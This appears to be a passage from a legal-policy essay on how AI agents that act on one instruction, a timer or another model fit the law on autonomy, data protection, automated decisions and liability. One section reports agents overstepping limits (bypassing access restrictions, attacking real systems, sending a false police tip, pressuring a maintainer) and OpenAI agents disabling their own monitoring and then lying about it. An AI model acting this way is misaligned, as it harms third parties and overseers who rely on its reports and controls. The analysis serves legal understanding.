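The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines an AI system in Article 3(1) as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and an ability to operate without human intervention.

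A system that waits for a person to tell it what to do can still qualify under the recital, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The Commission issued the guidelines in draft on February 6, 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act* (2025). The version dated July 29 excludes only systems designed to work solely with full manual involvement. A system that needs a person to supply its input still has some independence if it generates the output by itself and nobody has "explicitly and exactly specified" that output.

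EU law therefore does not use command dependence to decide what an AI system is. A chatbot is an AI system even though it produces nothing until its user types. A simple thermostat that starts the boiler while the household sleeps is not, because recital 12 excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The Act distinguishes these two machines by how their rules were specified, not by whether they need a command to start.

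The line is less clear than in the thermostat example. The Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI, although they drew their conclusions from knowledge that human experts had encoded. It also says that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", so the autonomy requirement excludes almost no system that can infer its outputs. Learning after deployment is optional, so an AI agent whose program never changes still qualifies. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

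The EU's wording closely follows that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD definition, quoted in *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), also describes a system that infers how to generate outputs, and adds that AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". In a 2024 memorandum, the OECD explained autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated to it. Autonomy in this sense concerns what happens after an initial human act. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses similar language in its framework for managing AI risk, which covers arrangements from "fully autonomous to fully manual".

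### AI agents under the AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* treats the existing definitions as covering them but calls the Commission's views "only preliminary". In April 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Act covered agents "mainly" through its rules on general-purpose AI (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*).

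Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, consider the omission deliberate, because the legislature wanted to regulate what systems do, not how they are built. They find that an agent meets every element of Article 3(1). An agent that asks for confirmation before each action and one that never asks both fall within "varying levels of autonomy".

Autonomy matters more for the duties that follow. Suppose an employer tells an AI agent to find a receptionist and comes back the next day. By then the agent has advertised the job, read the applications, rejected some applicants and invited others to interview. Nannini and colleagues list recruitment among the Act's high-risk uses. The Commission says additional requirements for these uses will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. One is that people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The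 Commission expects developers to consider the system's level of autonomy when they design that oversight.

Leaving the agent alone for a day thus does not exempt it from the Act, and makes compliance harder. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the requirements if its behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace.

Osmond and Jego think the Act's two main roles, the provider who develops a system and the deployer who uses it, don't work for agents. In their example, a business takes a freely available model, adds software that lets it act repeatedly, and connects it to a live database. The business has changed what the system can do, although another firm built the model. Nannini and colleagues offer a partial answer. The Act regulates the model and the agent built on it separately, so the business can be the provider of the agent while the other firm remains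 the provider of the model. This determines who must test and document each one, but not who pays if the agent hires the wrong receptionist or insults an applicant, because the Act leaves contracts and most claims for damages to other law.

### Intervention after the start

The US Defense Department defines autonomy by what a weapon does after the command. Under the 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Somebody has to activate it, so it can be autonomous and still entirely command-dependent. A semi-autonomous weapon may start in the same way and fly equally far without guidance, but it engages only targets that an operator has selected.

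The Department still counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator watches it and can stop it. It calls these weapons "operator-supervised" and exempts some of them, including certain defenses against incoming attacks, from the senior review it otherwise requires.

British traffic law gives much more weight to a human observer. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car is therefore not traveling autonomously while an attentive safety driver watches the road, even if she never touches the wheel. The Uber car in Tempe is a difficult case for this definition because its safety driver was probably not watching the road. The Act reduces the difficulty by authorizing vehicles according to what their makers designed them to do, so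 a car that is safe only with a watchful driver doesn't qualify for authorization just because its driver stops watching.

The two laws' different purposes explain most of this. The Defense Department wants commanders to think carefully before they field a weapon that picks its own targets, and a person with a stop button may be too slow to intervene. Parliament had to decide when the person in the driving seat is no longer the driver. While an authorized car is driving itself, the Act generally protects that person from prosecution for the way it drives, and it makes a company answerable to the regulator for how the car behaves. She may have chosen the destination and switched the system on, but those commands do not make her the driver. Few statutes depart so openly from the inference that an act is attributable to whoever ordered it.

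American telephone law shows how hard it can be to measure human intervention. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls made with an "automatic telephone dialing system". The Federal Communications Commission, which administers the Act, treated the capacity to dial without human intervention as the basic function of such a system, and courts had to decide how much intervention would make a dialer non-automatic. In *Marks v. Crunch San Diego* (2018), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that a dialer could be automatic despite needing some human help, because somebody has to switch on any dialer. In *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations* (2020), another appeals court held that a system that required an employee to click to place each call was not automatic.

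The Supreme Court made most of this debate unnecessary in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Facebook had repeatedly texted login alerts to Noah Duguid, who had no Facebook account. The Court held that the Act covers equipment only if it uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers, and Duguid had not alleged that Facebook's equipment did so. The Court noted that all devices require some human intervention, and it declined to decide how much automation is too much.

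It is much easier to tell whether a dialer uses a number generator than whether a human was sufficiently involved. But the Court's choice means that a company can text a stored list of customers overnight, with nobody in the office, without its system counting as an "automatic" dialer. A legislature that uses a technical feature to avoid arguing about autonomy may choose one that has little to do with the nuisance it wanted to stop.

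California returned to human involvement in SB 53, its 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. The law requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, meaning risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. One type of incident involves a model that acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. (A separate California statute, AB 316, deals with defendants who blame an AI system's autonomy for harm.)

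If a criminal ordered a model to attack a hospital's computers and nobody oversaw what it did next, the order would not exclude the model's conduct from SB 53. However, the law does not define "meaningful" oversight, so it is hard to say whether glancing at a progress report every few hours would qualify.

### Controllers, processors and instructions

European data protection law has a rule much like command dependence, but the rule applies to people and organizations. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides the purposes and means of processing personal data, which includes collecting, storing and using it. A processor handles the data on behalf of the controller and only on its instructions. If a processor breaks the rules by deciding the purposes and means itself, the law treats it as a controller of that processing.

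A company that acts independently therefore takes on more responsibility. The same rule can't work for an AI agent, because a controller or processor has to be a person or an organization. Somebody else must fill both roles, however independently the agent behaves.

In the search for a receptionist, the employer is the controller of the applicants' data because it decided to recruit. A developer that runs the agent on the employer's behalf is probably a processor. If the developer also keeps the applications to train its next model, it becomes a controller for that training because the purpose is its own.

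The problem is harder if the agent looks up applicants' social media accounts without anyone suggesting it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has long accepted that a processor may choose practical matters such as software. It reserves more basic choices for the controller, including which data to use and whose. The employer never chose to use social media data, and the developer can say that it didn't either.

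The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) raised problems of this kind in a January 2026 report on agents. It listed several new risks, including the difficulty of deciding who is a controller and who is a processor along the chain of companies behind an agent. In July, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) called for case-by-case analysis of these roles when several organizations help to collect training data. This approach is sensible and would presumably extend to agents, but it does little to help a small employer know its position beforehand.

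The ICO was firmer that some organization must be responsible. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January report, accepts that developers and deployers lack full control over what agents do. But they still decide whether to deploy an agent and how much risk to tolerate. Those decisions are a better basis for responsibility than the command, because organizations make them even when the command leaves the agent free to choose.

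The ICO also predicted that agents would not be conscious or have intent within the next two to five years, and said that they should not count as legal entities. The prediction adds little to the legal argument, because companies are legal persons without being conscious, and many animals have intentions but no legal personality.

### Vague instructions as a breach

A vague instruction to buy a kettle only makes it harder to say who chose the kettle, but an organization that gives an agent vague instructions about personal data may also break the law. Data protection law requires a clear purpose and allows only the processing necessary for it. The ICO warns organizations against defining purposes broadly enough to cover everything an agent might do, and against giving an agent access to information just because it might become useful. An employer who told an agent to "sort out our hiring"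 and connected it to every staff file could not defend itself by saying it had left the details to the agent.

Osmond and Jego argue that the ICO misplaces the problem, because software does not broaden its own purpose and an agent reads unnecessary data because a developer failed to restrict its access. This is largely right about the social media search, which the developer or employer could have prevented by blocking those websites. It is less convincing about inference. An agent that properly holds a résumé might treat a two-year gap as a sign of illness and mark the applicant down, and no access control would stop that. The ICO specifically mentions that agents may infer sensitive information while pursuing a goal that did not seem to involve any.

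Unlike an employer, the woman buying a kettle for her home has few duties under the GDPR, because it doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity. The companies behind her agent may have many. Her agent may also handle information about people who never chose to use it. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies for the EU, raised the case of an agent that can read its user's private messages. The people who wrote to the user haven't instructed the agent and probably don't know it exists.

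Several companies had planned to train AI models on messages obtained through agents or similar products. The Irish regulator announced on December 4 that they had committed not to do so. It treated the training as the companies' own act, even though users had connected the agents to their accounts. That follows from the ordinary rule about purposes, since no user connects an agent to an email account to improve the developer's next model. The regulator did not address the harder question of who the controller is when an agent uses the messages in a way that neither the user nor the company intended. It may have to soon, since it said in September that it expected more cases involving agents (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*).

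### Decisions without meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR sets a separate test for automated decisions. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Starting the process does not count as taking part in the decision. If an employer instructs an AI agent in the morning and the agent rejects an applicant that night, the instruction does not count as a person considering the application.

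A decision may still count as automated even if a person makes the final call. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score.

The UK rewrote its version of these rules in 2025, and the changes took effect on February 5, 2026 (Burges Salmon, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). The law firm Stevens & Bolton describes the test as whether a decision lacks "meaningful human involvement". People must still be able to learn about significant automated decisions, contest them and ask for a human to intervene. Knights' *What new ICO and CMA guidance means* applies the same test to AI agents, so an agent that makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement falls under the rules.

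According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, the UK regulator's draft excludes systems that only apply rules set by a human, such as one that accepts or declines payment cards by type. This resembles the AI Act's exclusion of human-made rules and Judge Lin's treatment of rote criteria in *Mobley*, since whoever wrote the rule has in effect already made the decision.

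The distinction reasonably identifies who made the decision, but it may protect applicants unevenly. The UK safeguards might not cover a fixed rule that rejects anyone without five years' experience, but they would cover an agent that weighs the same experience against other qualities. Yet an applicant rejected by the fixed rule may have more reason to want a human review than one rejected by the agent.

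The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organizations are inconsistent in what they treat as meaningful human involvement, and agents are likely to make this worse. An agent may make hundreds of small choices in an afternoon, such as which applications to open first, and a manager who approves only its final shortlist will never see the people it left out. The ICO doubts that organizations will be able to monitor growing numbers of agents effectively, and suggests that they may need other agents to do the supervising. A supervising agent might catch mistakes, but using one would not add human involvement to the decision.

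### The ICO's plans for agents

The January report is not binding, and the ICO's *Next steps* presents it as early thinking, not guidance. In March the ICO and three other British regulators published a joint paper on agents that set out five levels of autonomy, though Osmond and Jego deny that autonomy comes in levels. The regulators agreed that existing rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection applied to agents. In May the ICO (2026) promised dedicated guidance on agents over the following year.

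The ICO next issued a 37-page call for evidence on October 8, covering security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose, and the lawful grounds for using data. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the ICO combined its current expectations with questions, including how companies decide who is the controller. The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

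The ICO has left many details open, but it has made clear that a company cannot blame its agent. "Autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance," the ICO's Richard Nevinson said on the day of the call, as quoted by Stan (2026) in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

### One instruction and a day alone

The table applies each law to the agent that spent a day searching for a receptionist after a single instruction. For laws that cover only weapons or vehicles, the table shows the result for a machine that someone similarly starts and leaves alone.

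| Instrument | Question asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | Does the system infer its outputs with some independence from people? | The agent is an AI system, and the instruction makes no difference. |
| OECD definition | Does the system infer how to generate outputs? | The agent is an AI system with a high level of autonomy. |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Once active, can the weapon select and engage targets without further operator intervention? | A weapon that picks its own targets is autonomous, whoever activated it. |
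| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Does equipment control the vehicle, with nobody monitoring it in order to intervene? | A car designed to drive safely and legally in this way travels autonomously. |
| US Telephone Consumer Protection Act, after *Duguid* | Does the equipment use a random or sequential number generator? | An agent that calls applicants from a list is not an automatic dialer, even with nobody watching. |
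| California SB 53 | Could a model cause catastrophic harm through certain conduct without meaningful human oversight? | Human oversight is probably missing, but an ordinary job search does not threaten harm of that kind. |
| GDPR, controller and processor | Who decides why and how to use personal data? | The employer is the controller and the developer probably a processor. The agent is neither. |
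| GDPR, Article 22 | Did a machine alone make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects? | Rejecting an applicant probably qualifies. Choosing where to advertise does not. |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Did a significant decision lack meaningful human involvement? | The same rejection probably qualifies, unless the agent merely applied a rule that the employer had set. |

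## Long tasks carried out on a single instruction

An employer who asks an AI agent to find a receptionist gives one instruction, but the agent may take more than a hundred actions to carry it out. If a rejected applicant sues, the dispute will be about one of those actions. Whether that action counts as the employer's depends partly on how the agent came to take it.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a web page or send an email by itself. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a second program, called a scaffold, which passes the model's requests to other software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) quotes a short definition from the programmer Simon Willison, for whom an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The search for a receptionist would go like this:

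1. The employer types an instruction. The scaffold sends it to the model with a list of tools and any standing instructions from the developer or deployer.
2. The model writes a reply, which may include a tool call. This is a request to outside software, such as a browser, a payment service or a code runner.
3. The scaffold checks whether its settings require the employer's approval for that call. If they do, it waits. Otherwise it runs the tool immediately.
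4. The tool returns a result, such as the text of an application.
5. The scaffold adds the result to its record of the task and sends the record to the model, which chooses the next step.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the model replies without a tool call, the agent reaches a limit on time or cost, or somebody stops it.

The loop needs only the first instruction from the employer. After that, she takes part only if she approves a call, answers a question or interrupts. The developer and deployer influence the loop in advance, through the settings and standing instructions. Strangers also have some influence, because the model reads their applications before it decides what to do next.

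In a literal sense the model depends on commands throughout, because it produces nothing until the scaffold sends it something. But from the second round onward it is usually responding to a tool's result and not to a person's request. It is therefore true of every step that the model acted only when prompted, and this shows a person behind the first step alone. (Some agents do not need even that much, because they start on a timer or treat their own output as the next instruction.)

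### 150 actions and two approvals

In a hypothetical case, an employer types, "Find us a receptionist and set up interviews for Thursday." She watches the agent look up pay and other firms' advertisements, then she approves the cost of an advertisement and goes back to work. Overnight the agent reads 36 applications, searches for the applicants online, scores them and rejects 31. In the morning she approves a batch of invitations to the other five, by which point the agent has made 150 tool calls.

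| What the calls did | Calls | Specified by her instruction or approval | Made while she was watching or after asking her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up pay and other advertisements | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Paid for the advertisement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opened applications | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Searched for applicants online | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Saved notes and scores | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Sent rejections | 31 | 0 | 0 |
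| Checked the calendar | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sent the invitations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 150 | 44 | 24 |

Crediting her with 44 specified actions is generous, since that count includes opening the applications and checking the calendar on the grounds that any assistant would have had to do both. A stricter count would include only the two actions she approved, and she did not devise those. Even on the generous count, the model chose the other 106. Her instruction implied that somebody would be turned down, but it did not determine who.

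If the agent had a stop button that worked all night, she could have stopped any of the 150 actions. But she was watching, or the agent asked her first, for only 24 of them, and the rejections all went out while she was asleep.

Initiation is the hardest to count. None of the 150 actions would have happened without her instruction, so on one view she started them all. But the model's output set off each call, and only two of the calls also needed something from her. She therefore initiated either 150 actions or two, depending on whether a court asks who started the task or who started each action. Courts seldom had to choose between these questions with vending machines, because each coin led to only one action by the machine.

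Suppose an applicant complains about a rejection sent at 3 a.m. because of a gap in his résumé. If the act is described as recruiting a receptionist, the employer started it, set its aim and approved the result. If it is described as rejecting this man for this reason, she did little more than start the process that led to it. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one fits better depends on the law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Lin asked what job the employers had handed over, which fits the broad description. The European rule on automated decisions fits the narrow one because it applies to the particular decision.

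### Longer tasks

Agents can now complete some tasks that are much longer than this one. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, the best models had time horizons of about an hour, and time horizons were doubling about every seven months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new measurements for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

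METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon of 27 hours measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent works alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent might therefore get through more than three working days of a programmer's decisions in an afternoon, which leaves a supervisor less time to notice a bad one.

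METR calls its tasks "well-specified", meaning that they have clear success criteria that a computer can check. The instructions define what the finished work must do but leave most of the steps to the agent, so a well-specified task can include very few instructions about the individual acts that a court might have to attribute to someone.

The receptionist search is much messier than METR's tasks, since no program can check whether the agent rejected the right people. METR reports that agents do worse on messier work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the results useful, although the newest models came close to an acceptable standard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that going from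 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such figures greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmark scores and compares it with internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. By his ratios, the real figure is about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The companies' staff set different tasks from METR's, so both sets of numbers can be right, but the companies' data are probably the better guide for an employer.

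By definition, a model fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. A firm that knowingly gives an agent such a task, and lets it act on the result without anyone checking it, can hardly call an ordinary failure unforeseeable.

### How closely people watch

Some of the best evidence on supervision comes from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, which mostly covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. The study timed each "turn", from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early October, one turn in a thousand ran longer than 25 minutes. By January that threshold had risen to more than 45 minutes, and it then fell slightly.

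Claude Code asks its user to approve every action unless the user changes the settings. New users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that people start by checking each step, and later let the agent work and intervene when something looks wrong.

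If a court measured supervision by approvals, it would conclude that the most experienced users supervise least, even though they interrupt nearly twice as often as beginners. Anthropic argues on similar grounds that regulators should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its argument is reasonable, because somebody who has to approve 150 actions in a row will probably stop reading them. According to a later report from Anthropic, people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, which produces a lot of output to read. However, it is hard to prove afterward that a user was able to intervene, because the record of an uninterrupted turn looks the same whether or not the user was watching closely.

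People also seem to supervise less as the work gets harder. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these estimates and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. One reason for the drop is that a complex task has too many steps to approve one by one. Complex tasks are also the ones for which the instruction is likely to specify least.

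Agents make up for some of this by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code requested clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than its users interrupted it. This is useful, but the agent decides when the user gets a say. An agent that misreads an instruction without any sign of uncertainty won't ask. Geoffrey Fowler received his $31 eggs because Operator failed to ask him.

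Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, and gives sending an email to a customer as an example. At that rate, a task with 150 calls would include about one irreversible call, but the example hiring search included 31 rejection emails. The low figure may not apply to hiring, because nearly half the calls in the study were for programming, and programmers can usually undo a mistake before anyone outside the firm sees it.

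### Steps nobody asked for

In the fall of 2026, two AI companies and a government institute described agents that had gone well beyond their instructions. These cases came from tests and internal use, and in some of them the testers had switched off safeguards. They are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same, but they help show how the three questions work when an agent does something its user would have forbidden.

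Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, exploited a software flaw, or worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and considered the real-world impact minimal. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

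Fortune reported in October that a Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. Nobody at Anthropic had asked for a false tip or noticed it in time to stop it, so the company's only connection to the act is that it started the task. Anthropic was both the user and the developer, so a court would not have to choose between them as the Ninth Circuit did in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. But relying on initiation alone would be difficult for any offense that requires a person to know that the statement is false, as in the Law Commission's example of false messages to investors.

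In four more serious incidents, people did ask for hacking, but only of simulated targets, and Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. The American computer-access statute requires intention, and the testers intended to attack only a simulation. A victim would have a more natural claim in negligence against whoever should have checked the connection, which might be Anthropic or the outside partner that built the tests.

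Nobody supervised these tests closely enough to stop them. Anthropic didn't find one of the incidents, from January 2026, until August. To look for others, it searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that seemed most likely to matter. Records on that scale let a company find out months later, with another model's help, what its agents did, but they don't let a person intervene at the time.

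The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a comparable incident in July 2026. During one of its security tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It had started the test, allowed internet access and turned off the model's cyber safeguards. Those decisions connect the institute to the incident more firmly than its instruction does, because without them the model could not have reached an outsider.

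The institute later replayed the scenario, as described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although, when asked separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. This is awkward for any rule that judges users by how carefully they write their instructions. A careful instruction may deserve some credit in court because it shows what the user wanted, but in these replays adding an important fact to the instructions did not reduce the attacks.

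According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), on October 20 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. Because an agent has no beliefs for a court to examine, the court can only ask how a reasonable reader would have understood the instruction, and few would read a routine instruction as permission to weaken a safety system.

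These agents also affected the answer to the third question, whether a person could have stopped the act. That usually depends on what people did, as when Uber's safety driver looked away from the road. OpenAI relied partly on monitoring to notice and stop bad behavior, and the agents weakened that monitoring. A court might find that nobody could have stopped what came next, but it would be strange if that finding helped OpenAI. It would be better to ask why the agents were able to change the monitoring, which is a question about design rather than the instruction.

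### The comparison with an employee

A claimant could reply that employers are already liable for choices they did not make. A delivery driver chooses the route and the speed, and the employer still pays if the driver carelessly hits a cyclist. If the choices of a person, who has a will, do not relieve an employer of liability, it is hard to see why the choices of a program should.

The reply is right that a long series of choices by a model does not alone release anyone from liability. But the employer's liability for the driver does not depend on a command. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver drove across the road to block a rival's bus, despite his employer's written instructions not to obstruct other buses. The company was still liable because he was doing his job, though badly. Employers are liable for acts they did not specify or see, and even for acts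 they expressly forbade. The comparison therefore supports holding the employer liable for the agent's rejections, but not the idea that the rejections are hers because she commanded them.

Employer liability also normally starts with a wrong by the employee. A careless driver is personally liable, and the law makes the driver's employer liable as well. A program owes nobody a duty of care, so an AI agent's bad decision is not a wrong for which an employer can be held liable in this way. The claimant must show that a person was at fault or rely on a rule that does not require fault, such as some rules in discrimination law. Legislatures could fill this gap by treating AI agents like employees.

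It is also unclear who the employer would be. The woman looking for a receptionist did not train the model and cannot discipline it. She resembles a business that hires a worker from another firm for the day. In the English case *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), the board had hired out a crane with its driver to a firm that loaded ships. The firm told the driver what to lift, but not how to work the crane. He injured a man through careless driving and testified, "I take no orders from anybody." The House of Lords held the board liable, even though its contract with the firm said the driver was the firm's employee.

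The firm gave the command, but the board kept control over how the driver carried it out. If a court reasoned the same way about the receptionist search, it would focus on the company that controlled how the agent worked rather than on the employer. But the crane driver had one regular employer, which paid him and could dismiss him. With an agent, one company may have trained the model, another built the scaffold, and the employer herself may have chosen the setting that let it send rejections without asking her.

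## Agents that act without a fresh human instruction

The employer looking for a receptionist typed her instruction less than a day before the agent rejected anyone. Other agents act without such a recent instruction. They start on a timer, follow instructions that another model wrote, or act on a sentence in a stranger's web page. A person always did something earlier, but it may have been weeks earlier, and it may not have been an instruction. These agents make the question of initiation hard to answer, though for most machines it is the easiest of the three.

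### Models that write their own next task

AutoGPT, an open-source program that the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, popularized self-prompting, in which a model's own output becomes its next instruction. The user entered a role and up to five goals, such as increasing a small shop's sales. The program prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 for a plan and a command, carried out the command, and sent back the result with a fixed request for the next command. If the model's plan was to research competitors, that became the task.

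By default, AutoGPT waited for the user to approve each command, so a human act came just before every result. Its "continuous mode" removed the approvals. The user's last act was then to choose that mode and enter the goals, after which the program could run for any number of rounds. In practice it often repeated the same steps without making progress, so few people had reason to ask who was responsible for a step it took long after the user's last act.

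Newer agents can also create work for themselves after a conversation has ended. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, connects an AI model to its user's email, calendar and messaging apps. Its documentation describes an optional feature that infers follow-ups from ordinary conversation and delivers them later. If a user mentions a job interview, the agent might ask about it the next day. The last human act before that message is a remark the user didn't mean as an instruction, although she had earlier switched the feature on.

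### 1,440 runs from one set-up

OpenClaw also has a timer, the "heartbeat", which runs the agent every 30 minutes by default, day and night. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, each run sends the model a short prompt to follow a checklist, if there is one, and to send a standard reply if nothing needs attention. If the checklist file is missing, the agent still runs and the model decides what to do.

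Suppose the woman who bought the kettle sets up such an agent, tells it to keep her kitchen supplied, and then leaves it alone. It runs every half hour, or 1,440 times in 30 days, and the last run comes 30 days after her instruction. If she sleeps eight hours a night, 480 of the runs happen while she is asleep. If one run in a hundred led to a purchase she would have refused, she would have about 14 unwanted purchases by the end of the 30 days.

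The 1,440 is a maximum, because OpenClaw skips a run if the agent is busy or the checklist is empty. Limiting the agent to the hours between 9 a.m. and 10 p.m. would reduce the maximum to 780. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a faster timer for a rival agent, Hermes. That timer can go off every 60 seconds, or up to 43,200 times in 30 days.

The record of these runs could also mislead a court about who gave the instructions. OpenClaw sends the timer's prompt as the "user message", where the woman's own words would go. Someone reading only the raw record might think she had given 1,440 instructions, when she gave one. OpenClaw flags the runs internally, but its chat history hides the timer's prompts and the routine replies, so she may not notice how often the agent runs.

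An event can also start an agent. Nous Research's *Automation Templates* includes a template that has the agent review each proposed change to a software project and post a comment. The last human act before the comment is the proposal, which may come only seconds earlier and possibly from a stranger, while the owner may have set up the agent months before. The proposal triggers the agent much as a coin triggers a vending machine, and nobody holds the customer responsible if the machine drops the wrong drink.

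### Models that take orders from other models

A model can pass part of its task to a sub-agent, another AI agent that follows its instructions. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several sub-agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's innocent request is the last human act. Models then make at least two choices before the copying occurs, when they create the sub-agents and when they decide what the sub-agents should copy.

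Mukherjee and Chang would give the user's request "light" weight and the developer's design "heavy" weight in deciding who is to blame. This is easy to accept in their example, because the imaginary developer had rewarded the system for gathering data quickly, ignored warnings from its own tests, and let the agent create sub-agents without telling the user. If the developer had taken reasonable care, giving the user's request light weight might leave nobody with much responsibility.

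A single chain of models working for one user poses little problem for command dependence, because a person who uses one tool to operate another is still using tools. That reasoning is harder to apply when the chain branches. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a 2030 scenario in which an app offers to speed up a user's internet connection and the user taps "Yes". An AI agent then makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the user's home network has been using a defense contractor's network.

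By then some of the agents no longer exist. One of the agents involved seems to have taken prompts from both the user's smart speaker and an outside mapping service. The user's tap came only minutes before the agents changed the network, but it was a reply to a suggestion from the software. Tracing the prompts back might lead to the user, to a customer of the mapping service, or to no one identifiable from the records.

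Parts of this fictional story are already possible. Arbel and colleagues note that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, can direct up to 100 sub-agents. According to OpenClaw's *Automation and tasks*, scheduled jobs can also direct sub-agents, so a timer could start a team of agents while their owner sleeps.

### Instructions in other people's text

An agent reads emails, web pages and documents as it works. These reach the model as text, just as the user's instruction does, and the model sometimes follows a sentence in one of them as if the user had written it. Security researchers call it prompt injection when somebody plants such a sentence on purpose.

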